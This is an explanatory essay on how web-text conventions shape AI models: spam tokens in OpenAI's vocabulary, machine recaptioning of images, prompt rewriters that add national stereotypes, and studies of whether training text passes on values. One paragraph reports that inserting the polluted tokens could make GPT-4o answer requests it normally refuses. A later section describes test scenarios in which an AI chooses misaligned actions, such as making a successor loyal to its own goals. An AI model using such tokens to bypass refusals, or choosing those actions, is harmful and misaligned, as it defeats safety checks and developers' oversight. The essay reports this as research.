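Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to explain or repeat polluted tokens and ordinary Chinese ones. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the explanations, and repetitions counted as correct only if they matched the token exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

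| Model | Explains ordinary tokens | Explains polluted tokens | Repeats ordinary tokens | Repeats polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo has the older vocabulary, so it reads the same phrases in smaller pieces. It repeated all of them, which shows that the phrases aren't inherently hard to copy. It also explained them less well than ordinary tokens, so some of them are obscure, but its gap was only 14 points, compared with 44 for GPT-4o. The models differ in other ways too, so training the same model with each vocabulary would give a stronger comparison.

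The usual explanation is that the model saw too few examples of these tokens. According to MIT Technology Review, Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, said that developers often build the tokenizer early and later filter the model's own training data more strictly. The tokens then stay in the vocabulary after filtering removes most of the text that contained them. The Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp" had earlier caused a similar problem in English, making ChatGPT give unrelated answers.

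Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam remained in GPT-4o's main training data and was missing only from later stages. As evidence, they report that when a prompt contains a polluted token, the answer tends to contain related ones. A model could not learn these associations without training on the spam. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an essay on models whose weights OpenAI has published, also concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. One reader objected that the essay relies on the size of the vectors that represent tokens, which many other things can affect.

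Such tokens can also weaken a model's safeguards. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that adding them to a prompt could make GPT-4o start answering requests it would normally refuse. A separate safety check then blocked the answer, he said. He didn't publish these tests, so it is unclear how often this worked.

### Estimating the share of spam pages

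To estimate how much spam was in OpenAI's data, Zhang and colleagues used the rule that earlier tokens are usually more frequent. They modelled the frequency F of the token with ID number i as

$$F(i) = e^{a}\, i^{\,b}$$

and chose a and b to fit open datasets in which they could count the tokens. As a test, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%, so the method gave the right order of magnitude but was almost half too high.

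For GPT-4o, the researchers chose the name of a Japanese porn actress, which is token number 185,946. Using their formula, they estimated from that number that the name makes up about 0.000085% of the text. It makes up about 0.017% of the text on web pages that mention her, so such pages would account for about 0.5% of the data (0.000085 / 0.017). When the researchers mixed these pages into the Pile, an open dataset, at that rate and built a new vocabulary, the name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

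The 0.5% covers only pages related to one performer, not all the spam. It is also less certain than the close match suggests. The paper describes it in one place as a share of GPT-4o's training data and in another as a share of the Chinese part, which would be a much smaller amount. The Pile is mostly English, so the experiment doesn't recreate the Chinese part. A vocabulary also reflects only the text that OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's training data.

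The paper's claim that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello" is also doubtful. The two tokens have almost the same ID number, so the formula should give them similar frequencies. The factor of 2.6 seems to come mainly from weighting tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

### Are the tokens still there?

Deedy Das, an investor who used to work on Google Search, told MIT Technology Review that filtering out such spam isn't very hard. Simple keyword lists won't work, though. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) gives the example of a gambling brand whose name combines the words for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD". Blocking either word would remove harmless pages, while allowing both could miss the brand. The audit instead examines the longer tokens that the ordinary words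 combine to form.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o's vocabulary for later models. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-5 uses it. OpenAI describes the tokenizer of gpt-oss, its open-weight models from August 2025, as an extension of GPT-4o's with extra tokens for formatting conversations. Willison (2026) reports an experiment in which seven models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, had the same token count as one another on each of 31 test texts. The spam phrases are probably still in GPT-6's vocabulary, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed that the model uses the same tokenizer, and matching counts can't rule out that OpenAI replaced a few rare tokens.

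Companies can replace a tokenizer, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. They can also keep the tokens and train the model on more examples of them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has done this, because the published tests of models' ability to explain and repeat the tokens stop at GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

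## Replacing alt text with machine-written captions

Unlike developers of language models, who can filter or label the text they scrape but can't do without it, developers of image models can throw the text away, keep the pictures and have another model describe them. This method, known as recaptioning, is now standard practice. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) list relabelling by vision-language models among the things recent image generators depend on.

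### DALL-E 3's captions

In 2023 Betker, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI argued for recaptioning in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper on the image generator DALL-E 3. They show three scraped pictures with their alt text: "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" for a bathtub, "is he finished...just about!" for a quilt under an iron, and "23 (19 of 30) 1200" for a jar of rhubarb liqueur. They say that even when alt text describes the subject, it tends to omit details such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, their colours and any printed words.

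The researchers first trained a captioner, a language model that receives CLIP's vector for an image and writes a text to go with it. The captioner learned from the scraped captions, so it left out the same details people had. To correct this, they trained it further on a small set of captions that describe only the main subject. They made a second version in the same way, using long captions that also cover the background, style, colours and printed text. For the bathtub image, the first version wrote "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The second wrote a 75-word caption that also mentioned three pendant lights, a window and a potted plant.

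To measure the effect of machine-written captions, the researchers trained three image models on the same pictures for the same number of steps, changing only the text. The first model got only the original text, the second got 95% short machine-written captions, and the third got 95% long ones. The researchers then used CLIP to score how closely 50,000 images from each model matched captions. The second and third models scored slightly higher than the first against the original captions and much higher against the long ones.

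CLIP is unreliable for scoring long captions, though. It processes at most 77 tokens, so it would leave out the end of the bathtub caption. In *MONET*, a paper on an open dataset of 103.8 million recaptioned images, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP's scores for long captions agree poorly with people's preferences.

Betker and colleagues kept some original text to guard against the captioner's quirks. If every training caption starts with "a" or ends with a full stop, the image model may respond badly to prompts that don't, and developers may not notice the pattern in advance. So each time a picture came up in training, the program chose at random between its original text and its machine-written caption. The researchers tried using the machine-written caption 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the time. They abandoned the 65% model midway because it was far behind. The other three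 scored better as the share rose, but they were less than a point apart on a scale of 100.

DALL-E 3 was trained on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original text. The table shows how often its images matched the difficult prompts in the DrawBench set, as scored by a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

| Prompts | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
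| Lengthened by GPT-4 | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |

These gains can't all be due to the captions. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements that the paper leaves out. The judge also did no better than guessing on prompts involving counting. But people who compared pictures side by side also thought DALL-E 3 followed prompts better than Midjourney 5.2 and Stable Diffusion XL.

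### What a captioner can't see

DALL-E 3 was unreliable with specific names, such as the plant name *Arum dioscoridis*. Given a botanical drawing, the captioner often made up a genus and species, even when the right name was printed on the page. With birds, it made up the species or left it out. The person who posted such a picture often knew what it showed, and the title or alt text may be the only place the name appears.

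When only 5% of the captions are original text, an image model gets few chances to learn such names. Suppose a training set has 20 correctly titled photographs of a rare orchid, and each is used ten times in training. The orchid's name would accompany them about 10 times, and something like "a purple flower" about 190 times.

Alibaba kept website text in Qwen-Image's training data partly for this reason. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes three groups of training captions: captions, titles and tags from websites, text by Qwen's own captioner, and combinations of the two. The website text supplies names of plants and cartoon characters that the captioner can miss, and it helps the model handle short prompts. Alibaba hasn't published the size of each group. It filtered the website captions with two CLIP-type models, so captions that repeat words printed in the image may well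 be common among those that remain.

A captioner can also use the original text as a source. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) print the instructions they gave GPT-4o to produce examples for their captioner. GPT-4o had to describe the picture first and then look at the title. It could add names of people and places from the title only if it could infer them from the picture. This keeps out irrelevant titles, but it also keeps out names that the model can't confirm from the picture, which are the names for which the title is most useful. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less cautious method, "knowledge captions", which include background information that isn't visible in the picture.

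Other developers keep none of the original text. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator trained only on long machine-written captions, one to five per picture. The generator comes close to leading models on several benchmarks, but these mostly test whether a picture matches a detailed description, and rare names matter little for that. If a captioner doesn't recognise Greg Rutkowski's work, it will write something like "a fantasy painting of a dragon", and a model trained only on such captions won't learn to connect the painting with his name.

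### Alt text written by software

Machines also wrote some of the original alt text. Facebook adds alt text beginning "May be an image of" to photographs whose owners haven't written any, and Microsoft Office has offered descriptions that end with "Description automatically generated". If such a picture ends up on a public web page with its alt text, a crawler will record the text like any other. Counting these phrases in a crawl would give only a minimum figure for machine-written alt text, because it would miss text from tools that add no such phrase.

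A captioning model's mistakes could get into training data through websites' own alt text. If a gardening site fills in its alt text with software that names the wrong orchid, a developer who keeps the original text for its plant names would collect the error as if a gardener had written it.

### Instructions to the captioner

Recaptioning replaces the habits of millions of web authors with instructions from developers. Qwen-Image's captioner had to describe each picture in ordinary prose and quote any printed words without translating them. It then filled in separate fields for image type, style, watermarks, and distracting elements such as QR codes. Developers can use the watermark field to find marked pictures whose captions never mention the mark, and Qwen-Image's developers removed such pictures in a later stage of training. The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) prints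 a very similar prompt, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes recording printed text and watermarks separately so that developers can add the information to captions later.

The Chinese instructions in *LLaDA-Image* (2026) tell the captioning model to write captions close to what real users type, and not to write like an art critic or a journalist. The model may give a number only if it is clear. A second model then compares each caption with its picture and rejects captions with invented content or wrongly copied text.

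The captioner in *SeFi-Image* (2026) must write "at least N" when it can't count exactly. It isn't allowed to mention that a picture has no watermark, blur or readable text. Human writers seldom mention such absences either, but here the developers deliberately excluded them. Image models trained on these captions will get few examples of "no" and "not" unless another rule requires them.

In *Cosmos 3* (2026), captions for training on still images are structured records with set fields for subjects, background, lighting, camera angle and printed text. The developers chose this format partly to stop the captioner from leaving out important details.

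### Errors, omissions and house style

A longer caption has more room for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues checked 1,000 captions from each of several machine-captioned datasets, including their own, Hunyuan-Recap100M.

| Dataset | Visual details per caption | Details that were wrong | Captions with no invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapFusion-120M | 2.6 | 14% | 72.3% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 7.0 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
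| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 8.1 | 4.2% | 77.9% |

The average caption in Recap-DataComp-1B contained nearly two false details. Hunyuan-Recap100M's own developers reported its better result, after training their captioner to prefer accurate captions over ones with invented details. They also found that vision-language models trained on the new captions did at least 6.2% better across 15 tasks than models trained on alt text for the same pictures.

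Captions also leave a lot out, even after people have edited them. *RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark of questions about pictures to test how much of each picture its caption covers. Captions from one model scored 43.6%, and human editing raised this to 51.0%. The paper's method generates a new picture from the caption, compares it with the original and corrects the caption where the two differ. One round of this reached 54.1%.

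The choice of captioner also affects how well an image model follows prompts. Zeng and colleagues found large differences when they trained image models on the same pictures with captions from five Qwen models. For the MONET dataset, Aubin and colleagues compared captioners on 100 pictures and kept four. One of their examples is a diagram of a plant, whose web caption just repeats the heading printed on it. All four captioners describe the drawing, but one lists an "intermodal cell" among the labels, apparently a misreading of "internode". Recaptioning took about 79% of the 175,000 hours of processor time used to build the dataset.

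Aubin and colleagues recommend mixing captioners so that an image model doesn't pick up the habits of just one, but their experiment only partly supports this. They trained five image models on ImageNet, four with one captioner each and one with a mixture. The model trained on the mixture matched prompts best, as measured by a version of CLIP that accepts longer text, but the test prompts came in equal shares from the same four captioners, which favoured it. It did worst on a measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, scoring 8.0 against 5.2 for the best single-captioner model (lower is better).

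Some of the habits are easy to recognise. DALL-E 3's captioner wrote that the bathroom wall was "creating a serene and relaxing ambiance", and used "a touch of" twice in five sentences. The scraped alt text was an advertisement, and the caption that replaced it reads like a property listing. Zhang and colleagues forbid such comments in their instructions, citing "gives a sense of tranquility" as an example.

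Captioning models also sometimes produce a refusal instead of a caption. Qwen-Image's developers filtered out captions such as "Sorry, I cannot provide a caption for this image." If these had stayed in the training data, the image model could have linked apologies with the kinds of picture the captioner refused to describe, much as Whisper linked subtitle credits with silence.

### Gender and race in the new captions

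There is little direct evidence on whether machine-written captions treat gender and race more evenly than alt text does. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024) reports that more detailed machine-written captions worsened gender bias and contained more invented content. It did not examine race, and it compared these captions with the short ones that paid workers wrote for COCO, avoiding LAION's alt text because of its lower quality.

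Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe the people they had found in LAION-400M. The descriptions were positive overall and rarely contained crime words, so training on them would probably weaken the links between such words and particular groups. But the four examples they print suggest that the descriptions may keep another old bias, mentioning gender more often for women than for men. Two say "a woman" and two say "a person", although one "person" is wearing a thobe, a robe for men. A count across the whole set would show whether this pattern holds.

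Filters can add their own bias. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) cites research showing that CLIP may give higher scores to captions with gendered wording, even where it is inappropriate. A developer who uses CLIP to choose between captions could therefore end up with more gendered wording.

Developers can also ask for these details outright. FireRed-Image-Edit's form includes fields for the age, gender, hair and build of the main people in a picture, and Cosmos 3's records include demographic attributes when visible. But if captions gave the gender of every mechanic, the model would hardly ever have trained on text like a user's prompt for just "a mechanic", so some other part of the system might have to choose a gender.

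New captions don't change which pictures are in a dataset, either. Aubin and colleagues audited about 5 million of MONET's images and found that European and North American settings dominated.

### Long captions need long prompts

Most people type prompts much shorter than a 75-word caption. Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch by training models on ImageNet pictures with different shares of long and short machine-written captions. They tested the models on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about simple objects, on which a perfect score is 1.

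| Long captions in training | Prompts as written | Prompts repeated 12 times | Prompts rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Repeating the prompt twelve times nearly tripled the score of the model trained only on long captions, though the repetition added no information, so length by itself was a large part of the problem. Rewriting the prompt helped even more. It also helped the model trained only on short captions, so it must do more than match the length of the training text. Zeng and colleagues concluded that training on long captions and rewriting every prompt works best. They caution that GenEval may not reflect human judgement well.

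OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion with DALL-E 3. It instructed GPT-4 to expand users' short prompts into "extremely detailed" ones of 15 to 80 words. On DrawBench, longer prompts raised DALL-E 3's score by 10.6 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL.

Someone who types "a living room in Finland" hasn't said what is in the room. To write an extremely detailed description of it, a language model must choose the furniture, the people and the view from the window.

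### Snow in Finland, pubs in Britain

In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues studied what these rewriters add. They wrote 280 English prompts for everyday subjects such as housing, work, politics and holidays. They then translated the prompts into 14 other languages and added a place, which gave 31 combinations of language and place and, with the originals, 8,960 prompts. They submitted all of these to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and collected the rewritten versions. Users of the companies' websites usually can't see these versions or turn the rewriting off.

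The first measure is how far naming a place changes the rewritten text:

$$\text{CMS}(p, c) = 1 - \cos\big(e(p, \varnothing),\, e(p, c)\big)$$

Here e(p, ∅) is a vector for the rewritten version of prompt p with no place named, and e(p, c) is the vector when the prompt names place c. A low score means that the rewriter's output for that place is close to its default. The United States scored lowest on all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored highest, at up to 0.47. Some of that gap may come from the language, since the default prompts were in English.

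The second measure rises when the same few distinctive words appear regardless of subject. Switzerland and the Nordic countries scored highest, although the abstract emphasises non-Western places. At least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96% of Swiss and Nordic prompts. The rewriters added "snow" and "birch" to Finnish prompts, even those about politics or advertising. They added "chalet" and "fondue" to Swiss prompts, "pyramid" and "sphinx" to Egyptian ones, and "sombrero" and "mariachi" to Mexican ones.

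These words might only describe what the image models would have drawn anyway. Urman and colleagues tested this with two open image models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2. They gave both models the original prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and then the versions from GPT Image's rewriter. A vision-language model described the pictures so that the researchers could compare the words. With the rewritten prompts, the average on the second measure rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. Kangaroos and the outback became typical of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only with the rewritten prompts.

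India was a partial exception. The image models produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, so they had learned some stereotypes from their own training data. The rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

Each image model received both versions of the same prompts, so this is good evidence that the rewritten text caused the difference. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from stereotypes, because the rewritten prompts also contained more detail of every kind. A third version, as long as the rewritten one but without the national symbols, would separate the two effects. The full test covered only four places and one company's rewriter, though a smaller test on Switzerland gave similar results.

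A company can change a rewriter's instructions without the expense of retraining an image model on new captions. Urman and colleagues leave open whether changing them would be enough.

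## Whether these conventions pass on values

The people who wrote alt text, tags and subtitle credits weren't writing for a model, so they didn't decide what an image model would learn to mention, as developers do when they write instructions for a captioner. If a model still picked up a preference, a priority or a norm from their text, that would be unintended value transmission.

A model can learn four different things from a convention:

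- an association, such as Stable Diffusion's link between "vector art" and iStock's watermark
- a default, such as the white face that CLIP matches best with "a photo of a person"
- a ranking of better and worse, which LAION's aesthetic predictor took from photo-contest ratings
- a norm about what to say, as when DALL-E 3's captioner at first left out the details that alt text usually omits

Associations are the least like values, since a person can know that certain phrases advertise gambling without approving of gambling. Rankings are the most like values, but the contest voters meant to judge pictures, so a model trained on their votes unsurprisingly learned to rate pictures too. Whether defaults and norms about what to say count as values is disputed.

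### Five premises

The argument that conventions pass on values runs as follows:

1. A convention serves someone's purpose.
2. The purpose leaves a regularity in the text.
3. Training fits the regularity.
4. The model applies it where the purpose is absent.
5. There it works as a preference or a priority.

Whisper's subtitle credits are an easy case on which to test this argument. Subtitlers sign their work so that viewers know who did it, and Whisper adds such credits to its transcripts of recordings that no subtitler worked on. The first four premises all seem to hold, but Whisper reproduces the credit without the purpose behind it. It would be odd to say that Whisper cares who gets credit, or that it favours the broadcaster ZDF.

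### The convention or the world?

Accessibility guidelines, Google's advice to site owners and stock agencies' rules all document what people wanted from the text. But some patterns in the text serve none of these purposes, such as the file names that software copies into the alt attribute.

A more serious objection is that a regularity may reflect the world. If few women repair cars, captions about mechanics will mostly accompany pictures of men, whatever the captions mention. Figures for Stable Diffusion's training data allow a rough estimate of each factor's contribution. Women appear in 17.6% of the images captioned "mechanic", and in an estimated 9% of those whose captions don't state gender. So of the 41 percentage points between an even split and 9%, about 32 come from the photographs and 9 from the captions. The photographs also reflect people's choices about what to photograph and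 post, but those choices aren't metadata conventions.

Researchers can sometimes rule out this objection by keeping the pictures the same. Kamath and colleagues changed only the instructions to caption writers, and negation became far more common in the captions. Conventions therefore leave regularities of their own, though the mechanics suggest that these can be smaller than the ones already in the pictures.

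Models learn only the regularities that help with the training task. A contrastive model can ignore the word "under" because the rest of the caption usually identifies the picture. When a convention does help, models learn it and also use it where it doesn't belong, as when Stable Diffusion put a stock agency's watermark on an image of a Japanese temple garden.

### Is a default a preference?

The last premise is the weakest. An image model has to draw some face when a user types "a mechanic", and drawing the most likely one doesn't require a preference. A preference should also persist to some degree when the wording changes or a user asks for something else. Stable Diffusion nearly always draws the gender stated in a caption, so its default is easy to override. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone", and a preference for men would hardly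 depend on the choice of synonym. Its default to white people was more consistent, since nearly everyone it drew across the audit's four neutral wordings appeared white.

One reply is that a default can work as a priority whatever produced it. An online form that fills in "Mr" unless the user changes it puts men first, even if its designer never thought about it. Image generators do much the same when users don't specify a gender. However, this places the priority in the system rather than in the caption writers. Someone who writes "mechanic at work" under a photograph of a man may only be leaving out what readers would assume. Millions of such captions, combined with a training objective that none of the writers chose, produce a model that rarely draws women as mechanics. If none of the writers wanted that result, they had no such priority to pass on.

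The writers did share an assumption about which people need labels. Linguists who study markedness treat that assumption as a social norm, and a model that has learned to leave out "white" when describing people has learned part of it. In this limited sense the conventions pass on a norm about description, which is very different from passing on the writers' own aims. An image model doesn't acquire the aim of selling boots from millions of product titles, or a concern for blind readers from careful alt text.

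### Can training text change what a model chooses?

A language model gives advice and chooses between courses of action, so researchers can test it for something closer to a preference. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way people write about AI affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, changing the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of that text with a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the main training data. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well.

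The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources, but not those in the remaining scenarios, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

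| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| As found, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| As found, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook scenarios is the most impressive result, because the model was trained on no documents written for them. It was trained on about 2,800 documents per question for the article scenarios, so the fall to 9% there could partly be recall. Adding stories of bad behaviour had little effect by comparison, and none on the textbook scenarios.

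The comparison between the first two rows is the most relevant to metadata. Novelists and researchers wrote about dangerous AI for human readers, yet their text seems to have made a model choose worse. But Tice and colleagues changed what the text was about, whereas a metadata convention is a way of writing about any subject. The added documents also explained why the AI had rejected the other action, while product titles don't include reasons. Each model was also trained only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

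The result also makes associations harder to distinguish from values. Tice and colleagues describe their test as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A model could do well on it merely by associating the words "AI assistant" with good behaviour. But when developers use the model as an AI assistant, that association determines what it does. A language model's association about its own role can therefore work as a priority, which is harder to say of a link between "vector art" and a watermark.

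### Does later training override it?

How much the conventions in web text matter depends partly on whether what a language model learns from them survives further training on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. A regularity in the text can survive, though its effect is not always in the direction one would expect. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, including 2.15 million conversations. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on accounts of well-behaved AI. The model trained on stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that later training corrects bad behaviour more easily if the model has seen plenty of it.

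*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model on people's preferences. The researchers had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and similar questions. Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom". Relationship words outnumbered achievement words in the top ten for both, so the difference is one of degree.

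To see whether the preference data could explain this, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both base models with the same 77,000 preferences and the same settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. In runs on another dataset, roughly 100,000 preferences removed most of it. But two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still differed strikingly, perhaps because that group's method preserves more of the original model. Gemma and Llama already showed the same split before any fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues don't identify which text caused it, and nothing suggests that metadata did.

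Other experiments, which measured biases rather than values in the ordinary sense, disagree about how much later training matters. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently depending on whether its survival rate or its death rate is given. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. But *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that cues in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, made a model abandon an answer it knew in 5.3% of cases before fine-tuning and 57.7% after. Both findings can be true if pretraining mostly determines which biases a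 model is prone to and fine-tuning mostly determines how strongly they show.

The content of the later training makes a large difference. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama trained on 3,000 invented documents about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness lowered the score to 35.7%. Fine-tuning it on coding examples instead resulted in a score of 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the starting score on a test of 30 questions.

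Seawell and colleagues conclude that coding data preserves such values much better, but their reinforcement learning results are less encouraging. On a larger set of questions in several languages, the model scored 30.3% after reinforcement learning on coding and 15.4% after reinforcement learning on helpfulness. The starting model would have averaged about 44% on that set, based on the scores they give for English and other languages, so the coding version's score had also fallen considerably.

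The training method matters as well. In Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the starting point was a set of survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on mixtures of the two parties' answers and calculated

$$A = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

where n<sub>D</sub> and n<sub>R</sub> are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the Democrats' or the Republicans' majority answer. A score of 0.5 means that it leans neither way. Models usually ended up more one-sided than their data, as Stable Diffusion does with gender. Some of this would happen to any model that always gives the likelier answer, since a 70% majority in the data then becomes 100% in the output. But the effect remained when the researchers used the model's full probabilities.

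A second round of ordinary fine-tuning then removed the lean from all eleven versions of the model, including the most extreme, when the new data were close to balanced. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left the lean almost unchanged when the data were balanced, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning couldn't restore balance with any mixture of data.

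Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the outputs of the partisan ones. The smaller models picked up the partisan lean even when the outputs contained no explicit questions of opinion. Recaptioning also trains image models on text that another model wrote, so a captioner might pass on habits it learned from alt text even after developers have discarded the alt text. However, the experiment didn't include captioners, and the partisan leans came from deliberate fine-tuning.

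These experiments make it plausible that ordinary web text shapes a language model's priorities and that some of the effect survives, but they leave open whether a metadata convention can do the same. To test this, researchers could rewrite half of a large set of shop pages to give the same facts without the search keywords and sales phrases, then train one model on each version. They could then ask both models to advise people who may not need to buy anything. If the model trained on the original pages recommended a purchase more often, it would have learned the sellers' purpose as well as their phrases.

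### What records of training data contain

That experiment depends on knowing which text people wrote to sell things. Records of data provenance (where training data came from and how developers selected it) might supply this information. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, as electronic components come with datasheets. The questions cover why someone created the dataset, who paid for it, what it contains, how its creators collected and cleaned it, and whether the people in it consented.

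The first question in "Datasheets for Datasets" is why the dataset was created, not why the texts in it were written. The developer of a set of scraped captions could answer every question without mentioning screen readers or search rankings. The closest question asks whether the data were directly observable, reported by people or inferred from other data, and alt text would count as observable. Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets aren't meant for tracking provenance, but also that creators should adapt the questions, so someone could add one about why people wrote the text.

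*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit, guided by legal and AI experts, of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections. The audit recorded each dataset's sources, licences and lineage (the earlier datasets it came from). Readers can sometimes guess a text's purpose from its source, since people write differently on an exam site and on a forum. But this first audit covered data for fine-tuning language models, where developers choose examples to get a certain behaviour. It did not cover the billions of scraped captions and pages where conventions have most of their effect.

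Disclosure is now also a legal duty in the European Union, where the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Companies must name large public datasets and give the types of content, the period of collection, and the names and purposes of any crawlers. They must also list the domains that supplied the most scraped content, normally the top 10%. The main aim is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, which explains why the form covers the purpose of each crawler but not the purpose of the text it collected.

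The domain list would be the most useful part for tracing conventions, because it could show how much text came from shops, stock agencies or slide-sharing sites. But it covers only what a company crawled itself. If the company used a public collection such as Common Crawl, it need only name the collection, not the sites in it. The form also leaves out two practices that shaped the cases in image models. Its section on synthetic data excludes image descriptions written by AI, so a developer who replaced all the alt text needn't mention it there. Its section on removing illegal content excludes selecting data to improve a model, such as LAION's use of a CLIP threshold.

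One completed form gives an idea of what outsiders learn in practice. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model's training data include more than a billion images and that the crawled material came with "captions, alt text, transcripts, or other descriptive text". So alt text is still in the training data of a leading model, even though recaptioning is common. OpenAI doesn't say how much alt text it used or who wrote it. In the field for domain names, the summary lists only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources.

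Other companies have been no more specific. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 and found four summaries and one similar document, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. They graded each on 242 points. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with an A for transparency, and Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got a D. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries by August. It typically gave them a C for transparency and found that no company had named the websites it crawled.

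The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule that month, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Enforcement may produce the missing domain lists, but even a perfect summary wouldn't reveal why anyone wrote the text, because the form has no question about that.

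Dataset builders could record more about where alt text comes from with little extra work. Some developers of language models already keep each page's web address as a label for training. A crawler that collects images could do the same, and could note whether the alt text repeats the page's title, the file name or the words beside the picture. That would help separate text that software copied from text that someone wrote for the image, though it wouldn't show why that person wrote it.
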